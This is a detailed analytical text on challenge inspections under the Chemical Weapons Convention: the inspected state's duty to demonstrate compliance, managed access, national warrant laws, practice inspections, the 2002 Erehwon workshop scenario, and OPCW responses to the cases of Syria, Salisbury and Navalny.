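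The duty could also be one of conduct, which a state fulfils by making a proper effort to cooperate, whatever the result. The phrase "every reasonable effort" favours this reading, and so does the rule that the report must assess the state's cooperation. On this view, a government that obstructs the inspectors breaks Article IX even if it has no chemical weapons, and one that does everything it reasonably can has fulfilled the duty even if some doubt remains.

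The treaty takes a similar approach when a State Party has a military base in a country that has not joined the Convention and that country refuses to admit inspectors. Part II of the Verification Annex requires the State Party to take all necessary measures to secure access and, if it fails, to demonstrate that it took them. Asada infers that a state that can show this has not broken the treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the host government blocks access to the base, whereas a state that shields a building has chosen to do so.

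The duty is best read as one of conduct, and producing evidence is a large part of the conduct it requires. A state that gave all the access it was willing to give, but said nothing about what it withheld, would be cooperating in a sense. It would still fail to meet paragraph 49, which requires it to show something about what it has withheld. The wording supports this reading fairly strongly, but no practice confirms it, because no inspected state has ever had to perform the duty.

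In the example of the closed building, the governments would first ask whether the state had a genuine secret to protect and had offered all the substitute evidence it reasonably could. If so, it would have fulfilled its duty, and remaining doubt about the building would not by itself make it a violator. If not, it would have broken Article IX, but that alone would not prove it had chemical weapons.

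### A right to clear oneself

Article IX gives the inspected state a right as well as an obligation to demonstrate its compliance, because an innocent state may have a stronger interest in proving its compliance than the state that requested the inspection has in seeing the proof. The inspected state can propose changes to the inspection plan, and the team must consider them. It can ask inspectors to record information that they would otherwise have to ignore. It can also offer more than Part X requires, for example by agreeing to extend the inspection beyond 84 hours.

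The inspected state keeps this right after the inspectors leave, when it can send the Council its own assessment of the report and take part in the Council's review. Even before anyone requests an inspection, Article IX allows a state to ask the Council to clarify a situation that has cast doubt on its compliance.

An inspection can clear a state only of what the inspectors were able to check. If the inspectors find no nerve agent at a factory, other governments have good reason to doubt the accusation about that factory, but they learn much less about other sites. They also learn less about the factory itself if the state shielded much of it, so an innocent government has its own reason to shield as little as possible.

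### Limits in domestic law

A state normally cannot use its own constitution to excuse breaching a treaty. Asada cites a 1932 advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, for this rule. Paragraph 41 of Part X relaxes the rule by allowing states to take their constitutional obligations into account when they give access. The United States reportedly insisted on this clause.

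Asada reads the treaty as allowing a state to give less than full access if it fails to obtain a search warrant in time. The state must still provide some access and negotiate with the inspectors over how much. Paragraph 42 also applies, so the state must try to clarify the suspicion by other means. A constitutional obstacle therefore changes how the state must demonstrate compliance but does not remove the duty. However, Asada warns that the constitutional clause makes inspections less effective and gives a state an opportunity to limit access.

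The United States wrote demanding warrant rules into its 1998 implementing act (in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). The government must first ask the owner or occupant for consent, which may be withheld "for any reason or no reason". If consent is refused, the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue one if the government submits an affidavit with a fixed list of facts, such as the plant's duty to report data under the act.

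In the United States, a challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The government must give the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that someone has broken the act. Article IX requires only that the requesting state have a concern, so a request could satisfy the convention without establishing probable cause. This is more likely if the requesting state has withheld intelligence to protect its sources, as the experts at Tucker's workshop expected.

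The act bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Trapp describes an OPCW network of accredited laboratories for analysing samples away from the inspected site, and the act would exclude those in other countries. An accuser that distrusted the American government might distrust even a correct analysis done on American territory.

The act goes further on national security by letting the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten the country's security interests. The Convention gives states no power this broad. Article IX obliges every State Party to permit the inspection, and paragraph 41 of Part X lets a state protect its security through managed access while inspectors are on the site.

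Asada argues that the United States did not breach the Convention by enacting this power, because the Convention requires it to permit inspections but does not forbid such laws. It would breach the Convention only if a President refused an inspection. That seems right, though the power may already weaken the treaty, since other governments know that a President could use it.

Australia sets a lower standard for a warrant in its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, which remains in force. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's compilation (2014), a magistrate may issue a challenge inspection warrant if it is "reasonably necessary" to use inspection powers for the inspection. The magistrate does not need evidence that anyone has committed an offence. National inspectors may then use necessary and reasonable force to carry out the warrant.

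The Australian act also brings managed access into domestic law. At undeclared sites, and at declared sites that have no inspection agreement with the OPCW, the inspection team must consult the responsible Australian official and modify its plan as far as the treaty's managed access rules justify. That official and everyone else with powers under the act may use them only in ways consistent with Australia's obligations under the Convention. Another provision gives private secrecy stronger protection by letting the occupier of a site have the requesting state's observer excluded from all or part of it.

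Australian law also lets the government demonstrate its compliance without a challenge inspection. If another state asks for clarification about particular premises, national inspectors may examine them with the occupier's consent, as though a challenge inspection were under way, and report the results to that state. The two governments may also arrange a joint inspection if the occupier agrees.

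Faiza Patel King, an OPCW official who compares Australian and French law in Thakur and Haru's volume, warns that courts in either country could still block an inspection that the treaty requires. She finds it unclear whether an Australian magistrate would approve a warrant as a matter of course or examine the merits of the request. In France, a judge must authorise a challenge inspection at a private site and check, among other things, that the request complies with the Convention. King recommends setting the standard for warrants as low as possible and having courts decide quickly. Japan uses no warrants and fines those who refuse entry, which Asada thinks leaves a greater chance that an inspection will not take place.

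### Asada's test of effectiveness

Asada proposes that, to deter violations, challenge inspections must be possible at any time and must have a real chance of detecting a breach. Asada finds the first condition largely met, because a request leads almost automatically to an inspection, the accused state cannot refuse, and no quota limits how many inspections a state may request or receive.

Domestic law weakens that conclusion for private sites, and the American President's power weakens it for any site in the United States. Foreign bases create another gap, since a country outside the Convention has little reason to admit inspectors to a State Party's base on its soil. This gap does not arise where both countries have joined, and Asada gives the example of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. If any State Party, even Cuba, requested an inspection there, the United States would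 have to accept it as the inspected state, and Cuba would have to support the inspectors.

Asada is more doubtful about detection, because the inspected state may have about five days to prepare and can then use managed access to keep inspectors away from what they need to see. Specialists whom Asada cites believe that traces of chemical agents survive cleaning. If so, detection depends on whether inspectors can reach the equipment that holds them. Asada treats these restrictions as a compromise needed to reach agreement among governments with conflicting interests, and notes that no arms control treaty can be verified with complete certainty.

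The required chance of detection depends on the size of the violation. A common standard in arms control is that inspectors should detect a militarily significant violation in time for other states to respond. US senators once considered one ton of chemical agent as the threshold for military significance, and negotiators in Geneva reportedly had a similar figure in mind. The treaty sets no minimum quantity for a breach, so making a much smaller amount for a weapon is also illegal. Asada notes that terrorists, including those with a government's support, would need far less than a ton.

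Managed access probably hinders the detection of large violations less than that of small ones. A plant that makes agent by the ton needs reactors, storage and ventilation, and a state that covered or closed off all of these would have a lot to explain. A few kilograms could come from one laboratory, which inspectors might never enter under random selective access. The state would still have to make every reasonable effort to show that the unvisited laboratory was not being used for prohibited purposes, but a state making chemical weapons there would have a strong incentive to provide misleading evidence.

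## What practice inspections and table-top exercises have shown

Nobody has carried out a real challenge inspection, so the closest experience comes from exercises. Governments have staged practice inspections at their own bases and factories, with people playing the inspectors, the hosts and the requesting state's observer. The experts at the 2002 Washington workshop also worked through an invented case. Such exercises can test logistics and show whether a site can protect its secrets while inspectors are inside. They are much weaker evidence about a government that really is hiding chemical weapons, because the people playing the hosts usually have none.

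### British practice inspections, 1988–1990

Britain seems to have been the first country to hold practice inspections. In Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the minister William Waldegrave said that no other country had done so as far as the government knew. The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1989), a paper for the Geneva negotiators, explains that British officials wanted to know whether a real site could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security. In 1986 Britain had proposed that an accused state should have a basic obligation to demonstrate its compliance, but could propose alternative ways of doing so in exceptional cases where its security was at stake. Article IX later combined the same two ideas, so Britain was an early source of the combination, though not necessarily the only one.

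The practice inspections began at two conventional ammunition depots. In October 1988 four inspectors spent two days at a site of about 20 square kilometres with more than 200 storage buildings. They could go anywhere, pick cases of ammunition at random and have them opened. In March 1989 five inspectors visited a depot about a fifth of that size, where the hosts had prepared more carefully. Staff had covered sensitive displays, and the inspectors received only a schematic plan. Neither depot had anything secret enough to justify closing a building, so the organisers declared some areas "sensitive" for the exercise. The inspectors still thought they had learned what they needed.

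Five people were too few to both secure and inspect a very large site, so the British paper suggested adding a sizeable support staff. It also warned that a depot could ship out considerable quantities of ammunition in 48 hours. The final treaty gives an inspected state much longer than 48 hours before inspectors enter, with exit monitoring as the main safeguard.

Even a compliant host may have no quick way to prove that a single object, such as a shell, is not a chemical weapon. Handbooks of weapon markings were partly classified and were not conclusive proof. A portable X-ray machine could reveal liquid inside a shell, but it might miss some powders and might also expose secrets of the weapon's design. The hosts could fire the shell if they had a range, or cut it open with a small explosive charge, which is dangerous. Britain had not chosen a method by June 1989.

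Later trials were held at more secret sites. Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, told Parliament that Britain had completed six practice inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). In *Inspections on Request*, Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, recalls problems in the early ones (Cooper, 1990). Inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch", and when they finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more.

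That frustration led to random selective access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the bunkers to inspect. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff covered the sensitive features, and someone checked that the staff removed nothing.

At another site, where Britain designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them to inspect. The hosts covered sensitive objects, but only ones too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. They subdivided the most secret zones and let the inspectors choose again. According to Cooper, the team included a nuclear scientist but still could not work out the building's purpose or how much material it handled.

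This is good evidence that a state can admit inspectors to a very secret building without losing the secret, but weaker evidence that the inspectors would have found chemical weapons there. Cooper writes that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, but inspectors who open eight of 40 zones have only a one-in-five chance of opening a particular one. Cooper's argument works better as a point about deterrence, since a guilty government could not predict which zones the inspectors would pick and might not dare to let them choose. A bolder government might accept the one-in-five risk of exposure in the hope of looking innocent.

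John Walker of the British Foreign Office summed up the programme for the Washington workshop in 2002. According to Tucker, the main lesson for hosts was that "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided," on the condition that hosts limit the access and prepare the site carefully. Nuclear weapons sites are among the most secret places a government has, so this counts heavily against the claim that some buildings are too sensitive for inspectors. However, "some form of access" could mean a look from the doorway, which may not be enough to settle a suspicion.

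Cooper thought hosts should decide in advance the minimum they had to hide at each site. They could start with a restrictive offer, which might satisfy the inspectors, and if it did not, allow more access until only that minimum remained hidden. Walker similarly advised hosts to be open wherever they had no security concern, and to look up answers they did not know instead of guessing. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors felt they were being led.

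Heavy-handed treatment by the hosts could also backfire. In one British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had instructions to collect intelligence, and the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The hosts had a legitimate reason for the restriction, but outsiders would have had trouble telling the restriction from a cover-up.

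### Trials in other countries

West Germany held a trial in August 1989 at an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares, with some 35 ammunition stores. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes a team of two chemical weapons specialists, an expert on how depots are organised and two safety experts. The depot had a few days' notice. The inspectors stopped after about six hours because they did not expect to learn anything else significant.

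The inspectors spent only a small part of their time on the ammunition itself, and examined just two of the stores. They learned more from what the report calls secondary indicators. A depot that handles nerve agent or mustard gas should have decontamination equipment, rescue facilities and staff who take unusual care of their own safety. The inspectors looked at protective clothing, liquid waste, stunted plants, the medical station and the scrapyard. They also asked questions in quick succession and watched how the staff reacted. The escort refused to answer questions about guards and manpower on the grounds that they were irrelevant.

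West Germany concluded that such checks could dispel suspicion about a depot with sufficient certainty and without revealing secrets. The approach appeals to an accused state because the medical station and the scrapyard are rarely secret. It would work less well against a government that knew what inspectors looked for and had several days to remove it, or that stored a few chemical shells without the usual precautions.

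Other trials followed in 1990. Negotiators received the German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) in June and the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) in July. A chronology printed with Cooper's article also lists a French trial at an army ammunition depot on 6 and 7 June, after which France called for more trials. That August the United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed to hold two trials together. CBW Events' document catalogue, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists a report on two joint British-German practice inspections in February 1991 and a British paper on practice inspections at civil chemical plants that June.

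By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW representatives taking part. Tucker notes that all these trials used small teams of about ten people. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. At American military sites the hosts tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible, whereas chemical companies gave some of the best briefings during routine inspections.

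The British and West German accounts do not mention any mock chemical weapons hidden for the inspectors to find. An inspection that clears a compliant depot in six hours shows that a quick all-clear is possible, but not how often the same team would clear a depot that was hiding weapons. To estimate that, organisers would have to hide mock weapons at some sites and not at others, without telling the inspectors which, and count how many of the sites with mock weapons the inspectors cleared.

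Even then, the hosts would not behave like a government with a real programme to lose. The experts in Washington thought that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building containing filled chemical munitions, because refusing would do it less political damage than being caught. Officials in a trial have no such incentive. The trials are therefore best taken as evidence of how an honest state with secrets would behave, which is the kind of state the managed access rules were written to protect.

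### The Washington workshop of May 2002

The workshop's 28 experts considered the inspection of a large and complex plant, which small trials had not tested. They discussed a scenario written by Thomas Cataldo of the US Department of Defense. The accused state was an invented country, the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, where a radical student group had seized power in 1990 and nationalised foreign factories.

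In the scenario, the United States suspects Erehwon of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared state-owned complex built by an American company. A worker told an American paediatrician that a plant there made "gas warfare agents", but the paediatrician does not know the worker's name. American intelligence has intercepted a call in which two managers argue about missing ingredients, including one usable in nerve agent, for a defence ministry order. Infrared images also show unusual activity at night. Each piece of evidence has a possible innocent explanation, as would probably be true in a real case where a government wanted an inspection.

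The site covers about 700 acres and has about 50 structures, including production buildings, research laboratories, a pilot plant, repair shops and a waste-treatment works. The Technical Secretariat decides to send 30 inspectors with six tonnes of equipment. It cannot find enough seats on one aircraft, so four inspectors go ahead and the other 26 follow the next day on three flights. Erehwon's officials insist that no one leave for the site until the whole team has arrived and the equipment has been examined. They then lodge the 30 inspectors in a scout camp that has only 25 bunks.

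Erehwon follows the timetable exactly and lets the inspectors in at hour 108, nearly six days after the United States filed its request. The inspectors find that the authorities have told all the workers to stay at home. The authorities explain, reasonably, that an empty plant is easier to move around and needs only one open gate. But the site normally employs about 600 people, and the inspectors can now interview only its manager. They also lose time at several buildings while someone looks for the keys.

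On the third day the officials restrict access to a three-storey research laboratory, citing confidential government work. The inspectors may enter five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. The five rooms are empty and dimly lit, with fume hoods, which are ventilated enclosures for hazardous work. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a central hallway and asks to see it. The officials refuse because it was not among the rooms selected.

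The next day Erehwon refuses to let the inspectors sample some drums that appear to contain chemical waste. It offers samples of the outflow from the waste-treatment works instead, provided that the inspectors use blinding software. They find no Schedule 1 chemicals (the category that includes the best-known warfare agents) or their breakdown products. The outflow is a poor substitute for the drums because the works also treats waste from other factories in the area, so the inspectors can learn little from it about the contents of any particular drum.

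After 84 hours the team has had some access to every structure and has found no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, but it leaves with unresolved ambiguities. Erehwon then tells the Executive Council that the inspection was abusive and demands compensation from the United States.

Erehwon may have been allowed to send the workers home and use all 108 hours. But it also closed ten laboratory rooms and the high-security area, and a state that withholds access must try to clarify the suspicion in another way. The scenario mentions no such effort for the laboratory. If the duty to demonstrate compliance is a duty of conduct, Erehwon probably failed to meet it there, whether or not it was making weapons.

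The scenario leaves out whether Erehwon was guilty, so the experts could not check whether the inspectors had missed anything. Its author also decided every move Erehwon made. The case is therefore evidence of how knowledgeable people thought a reluctant government might use the rules, not of how such a government has behaved.

The experts expected each inspector on a team of 30 to spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting. Only about ten would therefore be inspecting at any moment, and the team would also have to watch the gates day and night. At a site with 50 structures, it would have little time for each, so the experts advised drawing up a "hit list" of buildings for the first day and revising it as findings came in.

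The experts also identified missing skills. The Secretariat had few interpreters who understood technical vocabulary, and the treaty required a lengthy approval process before outside linguists could join a team. The experts wanted people who could audit production logs, purchase orders and overtime sheets. The OPCW did not recruit forensic computing specialists, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed, and the host could restrict even that.

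### Choosing five rooms out of fifteen

The laboratory visit shows how much the chance of finding evidence under random selective access depends on the number of rooms that contain it. If one of 15 rooms contains evidence, inspectors who open five have a 5/15, or one-third, chance of finding it. If three rooms contain evidence, the chance that all five choices miss is 12/15 × 11/14 × 10/13 × 9/12 × 8/11, or about 26%, so the chance of finding at least one of the three is about 74%.

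| Rooms or zones with evidence | Workshop laboratory, 5 of 15 rooms opened | British nuclear components building, 8 of 40 zones opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 57% | 36% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% |

Random selection is therefore fairly good at exposing an activity spread through a building but poor at exposing one confined to a single room. These percentages are upper limits, because they assume inspectors recognise the evidence when they enter the right room. Erehwon had about five days to clear the building, and an empty room with a fume hood may look the same whether chemists worked there on pesticides or on nerve agent.

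An inspection that finds nothing should therefore change few minds. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the laboratory has exactly one room used for prohibited work or none. If the inspectors open five rooms and find nothing, the probability that there is such a room falls only from 50% to 40%. If the government instead thinks three such rooms or none equally likely, the probability falls to about 21%.

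Some experts thought random selection was probably the wrong method for this laboratory. Tucker explains that it works best on buildings or spaces that look identical from outside and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Inspectors looking at such bunkers from outside have little reason to prefer one over another. The rooms of a research building differ in ways that can be informative.

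Several participants wanted the team to walk through the whole building with the doors open and then choose five rooms for detailed inspection. In the scenario, this would have let the inspectors see the high-security area before choosing. If the walk-through had let them correctly rule out seven of the 15 rooms, and only one of the other eight held evidence of a violation, choosing five of those eight at random would have given them a 63% chance of including it. If the walk-through had narrowed the search to five rooms, they could have inspected them all.

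A walk-through has the drawback of showing inspectors every room, including those the host wants to hide. The host could cover the most sensitive equipment first, but sometimes the layout itself is secret. The workshop's participants accepted random selection for nuclear weapons facilities because comprehensive access would reveal too much about how the weapons are made. For an ordinary research laboratory, the walk-through seems the fairer compromise, because the host gives up a limited amount of secrecy and the inspectors' five choices become much more useful.

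### Samples, time and blinding

Inspectors can analyse very few samples in 84 hours, so chemical analysis may not settle what a visual inspection leaves open. In 2002 the Secretariat estimated a maximum of two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two waste water samples. That is seven at most for a site the size of Chamberlain. The inspectors would therefore have to choose sampling points they had good reason to suspect, which makes a refusal such as the one over the drums more damaging.

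The team's main instrument is a gas chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture into its components, and the spectrometer produces a pattern for each one, which software compares with a library of known chemicals. Unpacking, calibrating and testing the equipment takes about four to six hours. Some compounds need chemical treatment before the instrument can detect them.

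According to Tucker, inspectors should have results before they leave if they take their samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which means within the first 36 hours of an 84-hour inspection. For later samples, they may have to use a laboratory elsewhere or ask for more time, which the host can refuse. A host can therefore benefit considerably from delaying access to a sampling point for a day. Using the plant's own instruments could save time, but the inspectors would trust the results only if they fully controlled the analysis.

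Blinding further reduces the value of each sample. The OPCW required it in 2002, and the software had five levels, each hiding more than the last. At the fifth level, the inspectors receive only a yes or no on whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical. They do not learn which chemical the software detected or whether its pattern matches the library fully or partly. The analyst also cannot tell whether the machine is working properly.

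Both answers are hard to use because a "no" could come from a faulty instrument, and a "yes" from a partial match that an analyst would reject on seeing the full pattern. An innocent host that insists on the strictest level therefore risks a false alarm that the hidden data would have dispelled.

The host and the inspectors negotiate the level, but the inspectors cannot easily change it later on the same machine. To examine a suspicious result more closely, they would need a second instrument, but the equipment list in the Washington scenario had only one. The mobile system also does not report chemicals outside the treaty's schedules. If inspectors suspected a new kind of agent, they would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory.

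The workshop's proceedings recommend a simpler form of protection, in which inspectors offer to carry out every analysis in the host's presence. The host could then see what they were doing with the sample, and the inspectors would keep the full result. This would suit a host worried about careless handling or unauthorised tests, but would do less for one that wanted to keep its manufacturing process secret from the inspectors.

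### The OPCW's own exercises

OPCW inspectors train for challenge inspections alongside investigations of alleged use. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes an exercise in Slovakia in May 2025 as the latest practical rehearsal. Thirteen inspectors worked through scenarios of both kinds while handling live chemical agents. They practised reconnaissance, sampling and chain of custody (the record of who has held a sample since its collection).

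In the preceding months, 16 people attended a workshop on both procedures in December 2024, and 11 took an introductory course in March 2025. Ten people practised setting up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic in December 2024, and 18 inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation, with role-playing, in The Hague in April 2025. Negotiation is a skill the British found essential in their trials. But the Slovak team was less than half as large as the one in the Washington scenario, and a live-agent exercise mainly tests whether inspectors can work safely and preserve evidence, not whether they can get past a reluctant host.

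The OPCW reported that it had maintained its readiness but listed arrangements that governments still had to make. Of the 193 States Parties, 144 had issued or promised two-year visas for inspectors or required no visa, while 20 had not replied or had sent unsuitable information. Fifty-one had not named the points of entry where inspectors should arrive, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for the team's use. The OPCW was also still asking governments to provide aircraft at short notice. In the Washington scenario 23 years earlier, its team had been split across four commercial flights.

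Keeping experienced staff is another difficulty. OPCW inspectors can learn how to conduct a challenge inspection only from training and exercises, and they normally serve for no more than seven years. In November 2024 the member states allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW says this has noticeably improved its work, mainly because returning inspectors share what they know.

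## Accusations since 1997 and the procedures used instead

As of early December 2026, almost certainly no State Party has requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW confirmed in July 2025 that none had, and that nobody had requested an investigation of alleged use either. After a new accusation against Russia in February 2026, Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* again described the inspection procedure as never used. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), delivered in March, discusses the open disputes and mentions only other procedures. A later request would have been hard to keep secret, since the whole Council would have received it.

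Governments have made many accusations since 1997, but the Secretariat cannot act on them by itself. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) told the Council that only the States Parties can take decisive action on credible allegations of use. The procedure governments chose therefore largely determined where inspectors could go and how much the accused state had to show them.

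### Iran and Cuba

The United States has accused Iran of breaking the Convention for many years, mostly in speeches and its own compliance reports. In November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, said that Iran had never declared the chemical munitions it sent to Libya in the 1980s and had not fully declared its riot control agents (chemicals such as tear gas). Iran rejected the charges. The claim about Libya had some physical support, because Libya's new government declared hidden chemical munitions after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. But the United States did not request a challenge inspection in Iran, so Iran never had to do more than deny the accusation.

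Cuba brought its best-known charge against the United States under a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1997 it said that an American government crop-spraying plane had released a plant pest, *Thrips palmi*, while flying over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only made smoke to alert a nearby airliner. The convention has no inspectors, so its members met in Geneva in August 1997 to compare the two governments' papers. The chairman reported in December that they could not reach a definite conclusion. No independent party had examined both the infested fields in Cuba and the American aircraft.

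### Syria under the Assad government

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It is the only accused state in which the OPCW has investigated over many years, and it provides the best evidence of how a reluctant government behaves when inspectors are in the country. No state used the special inspection right that the Council created for Syria in 2013, and three groups within the Secretariat investigated instead.

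Since 2014, the Declaration Assessment Team has checked whether Syria declared its whole programme. Its experts compare the declaration with documents, samples and interviews, and they long depended on the Syrian government for these. By October 2024, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, admitting to parts of the programme that it had left out. The team had listed 26 unresolved issues. Syria could present each amendment as an effort to demonstrate compliance, even though it proved that the previous version had been incomplete.

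The Fact-Finding Mission, also set up in 2014, establishes whether someone used toxic chemicals as weapons in a reported incident, but not who used them. Its teams interview witnesses, examine medical records and take samples, sometimes without reaching the site. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes one of the best-known incidents, in which a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018. Inspectors first reached that site two weeks later. Such a delay matters more for physical evidence than for interviews, because people can move or remove the evidence in the meantime.

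A joint body of the UN and the OPCW named the perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties gave the task to the Secretariat, which created the Investigation and Identification Team. The team is not a court and cannot punish anyone. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe that a particular party carried out an attack, which is lower than the criminal standard.

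The Assad government refused to cooperate with the team, but the team published its first findings in April 2020. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts, the team blamed the government for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017. That was three years after Syria had given up its declared stockpile, so the government had either hidden some sarin or made more. The OPCW demanded that Syria declare the facilities behind the attacks. When Syria did not, the Conference suspended its voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15.

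The OPCW could therefore find a breach and impose a penalty without entering the suspected facilities. Attacks leave witnesses, victims and pieces of munitions, and investigators can reach much of this evidence without the accused government's help. A hidden stockpile leaves far less evidence, and although inspectors visited Syria for years, they could not establish what remained of the programme or where it was.

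### Syria since the change of government

After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave the OPCW much wider access. The Director-General said in a March 2026 statement that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the old programme. Between March 2025 and March 2026 inspectors visited 20 of them. They interviewed people who had worked on the programme, took 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026 the authorities handed over another 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Samples from one undeclared location contained indicators of nerve agents.

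AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May that an OPCW team had also found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, with the new authorities' support. This is strong evidence that a government can conceal chemical weapons for over a decade while receiving inspectors, at least if the inspectors depend on that government for access and information. It is weaker evidence about challenge inspections, because nobody tried one. An accuser would have had to name the right site out of a hundred or more, but inspectors would then have had a right to enter it.

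A host state can lose evidence even when it cooperates. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat and Syria postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the Secretariat advised Syria to leave the cylinders where they were. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors saw some possible fragments at the scrapyard.

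Syria opened an investigation and sent the OPCW further information. The episode may have been a blunder rather than concealment, but either way the inspectors have lost most of what they could have learned from the cylinders. The challenge procedure's five days of warning are short compared with the five months in this case.

The change helped the attribution team a great deal, because the new authorities gave it access to Syrian territory and to original documents. Its fifth report, published in January 2026, covered an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the air force's Tiger Forces had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. The new authorities had little reason to protect their predecessors, so their openness is weak evidence of how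 a government would act if it were itself implicated.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), a statement by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says 66 States Parties co-sponsored the decision. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) gives the reason as a "significant change in circumstances".

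Syria had not yet proved that its declaration was complete, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open as of March. The Council seems to have given Syria credit for its new government and its cooperation, much as one would expect if the duty to demonstrate compliance were a duty of conduct. The comparison is loose because the decision did not follow a challenge inspection.

*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The shortfall might force the organisation to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria.

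### Salisbury and the technical assistance visit

Outside Syria, governments have mostly used Article VIII, paragraph 38(e) of the Convention, which requires the Secretariat to give States Parties technical assistance and technical evaluation. In a technical assistance visit, a government invites OPCW experts to its own territory, typically to collect samples and have independent laboratories analyse them. The government doesn't need a Council vote or have to accuse anyone. It also has a say in how much of the report other governments and the public see.

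Such a visit gives the experts access to places in the inviting state, such as streets and hospitals, but not to the accused state's sites, because their right of entry comes from the invitation. The accused state does not become an inspected state, so the duty to demonstrate compliance under paragraph 11 of Article IX does not arise. At best, the experts can establish which chemical harmed the victims and sometimes how pure it was, but they cannot look for the place where it was made.

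Britain used the procedure after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury on 4 March 2018. The British government blamed Russia and gave it until the end of 13 March to explain itself. Russia objected that the Convention provided for clarification requests with a ten-day deadline. Meier and Kelle (2021) note that Russia itself proposed using the clarification procedure.

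Britain instead asked the OPCW to verify its analysis. A team took blood and environmental samples, and in April the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a nerve agent of the Novichok type developed in the Soviet Union. In June two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and one of them died. Britain asked the OPCW to extend its assistance, and the second operation found the same agent. The OPCW's *Technical Assistance Visit* page lists both operations.

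These results were good evidence about the chemical because they came from laboratories that Britain did not run. The case against Russia rested on other evidence, including British intelligence and police work, which the OPCW did not assess. Russia denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, but the Executive Council rejected it in April 2018, with six votes in favour, 15 against and 17 abstentions. Russia could say that it had offered to cooperate, but its proposal would have given it a role in investigating the crime in Britain, whereas a challenge inspection would have opened a site in Russia.

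The dispute led the States Parties to add Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019, but it did not lead to a Russian declaration. The UK government's *26th OPCW Conference of States Parties* (2021) still called on Russia to declare any Novichok programme, and Russia was still sending the OPCW notes about Salisbury and Amesbury in February 2026.

### The Navalny poisoning of 2020

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia. Doctors treated him in Omsk for two days before he was flown to Berlin, where German military chemists identified a Novichok-type agent. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), Germany asked for technical assistance on 4 September. OPCW experts took samples from Navalny in Berlin, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the German finding.

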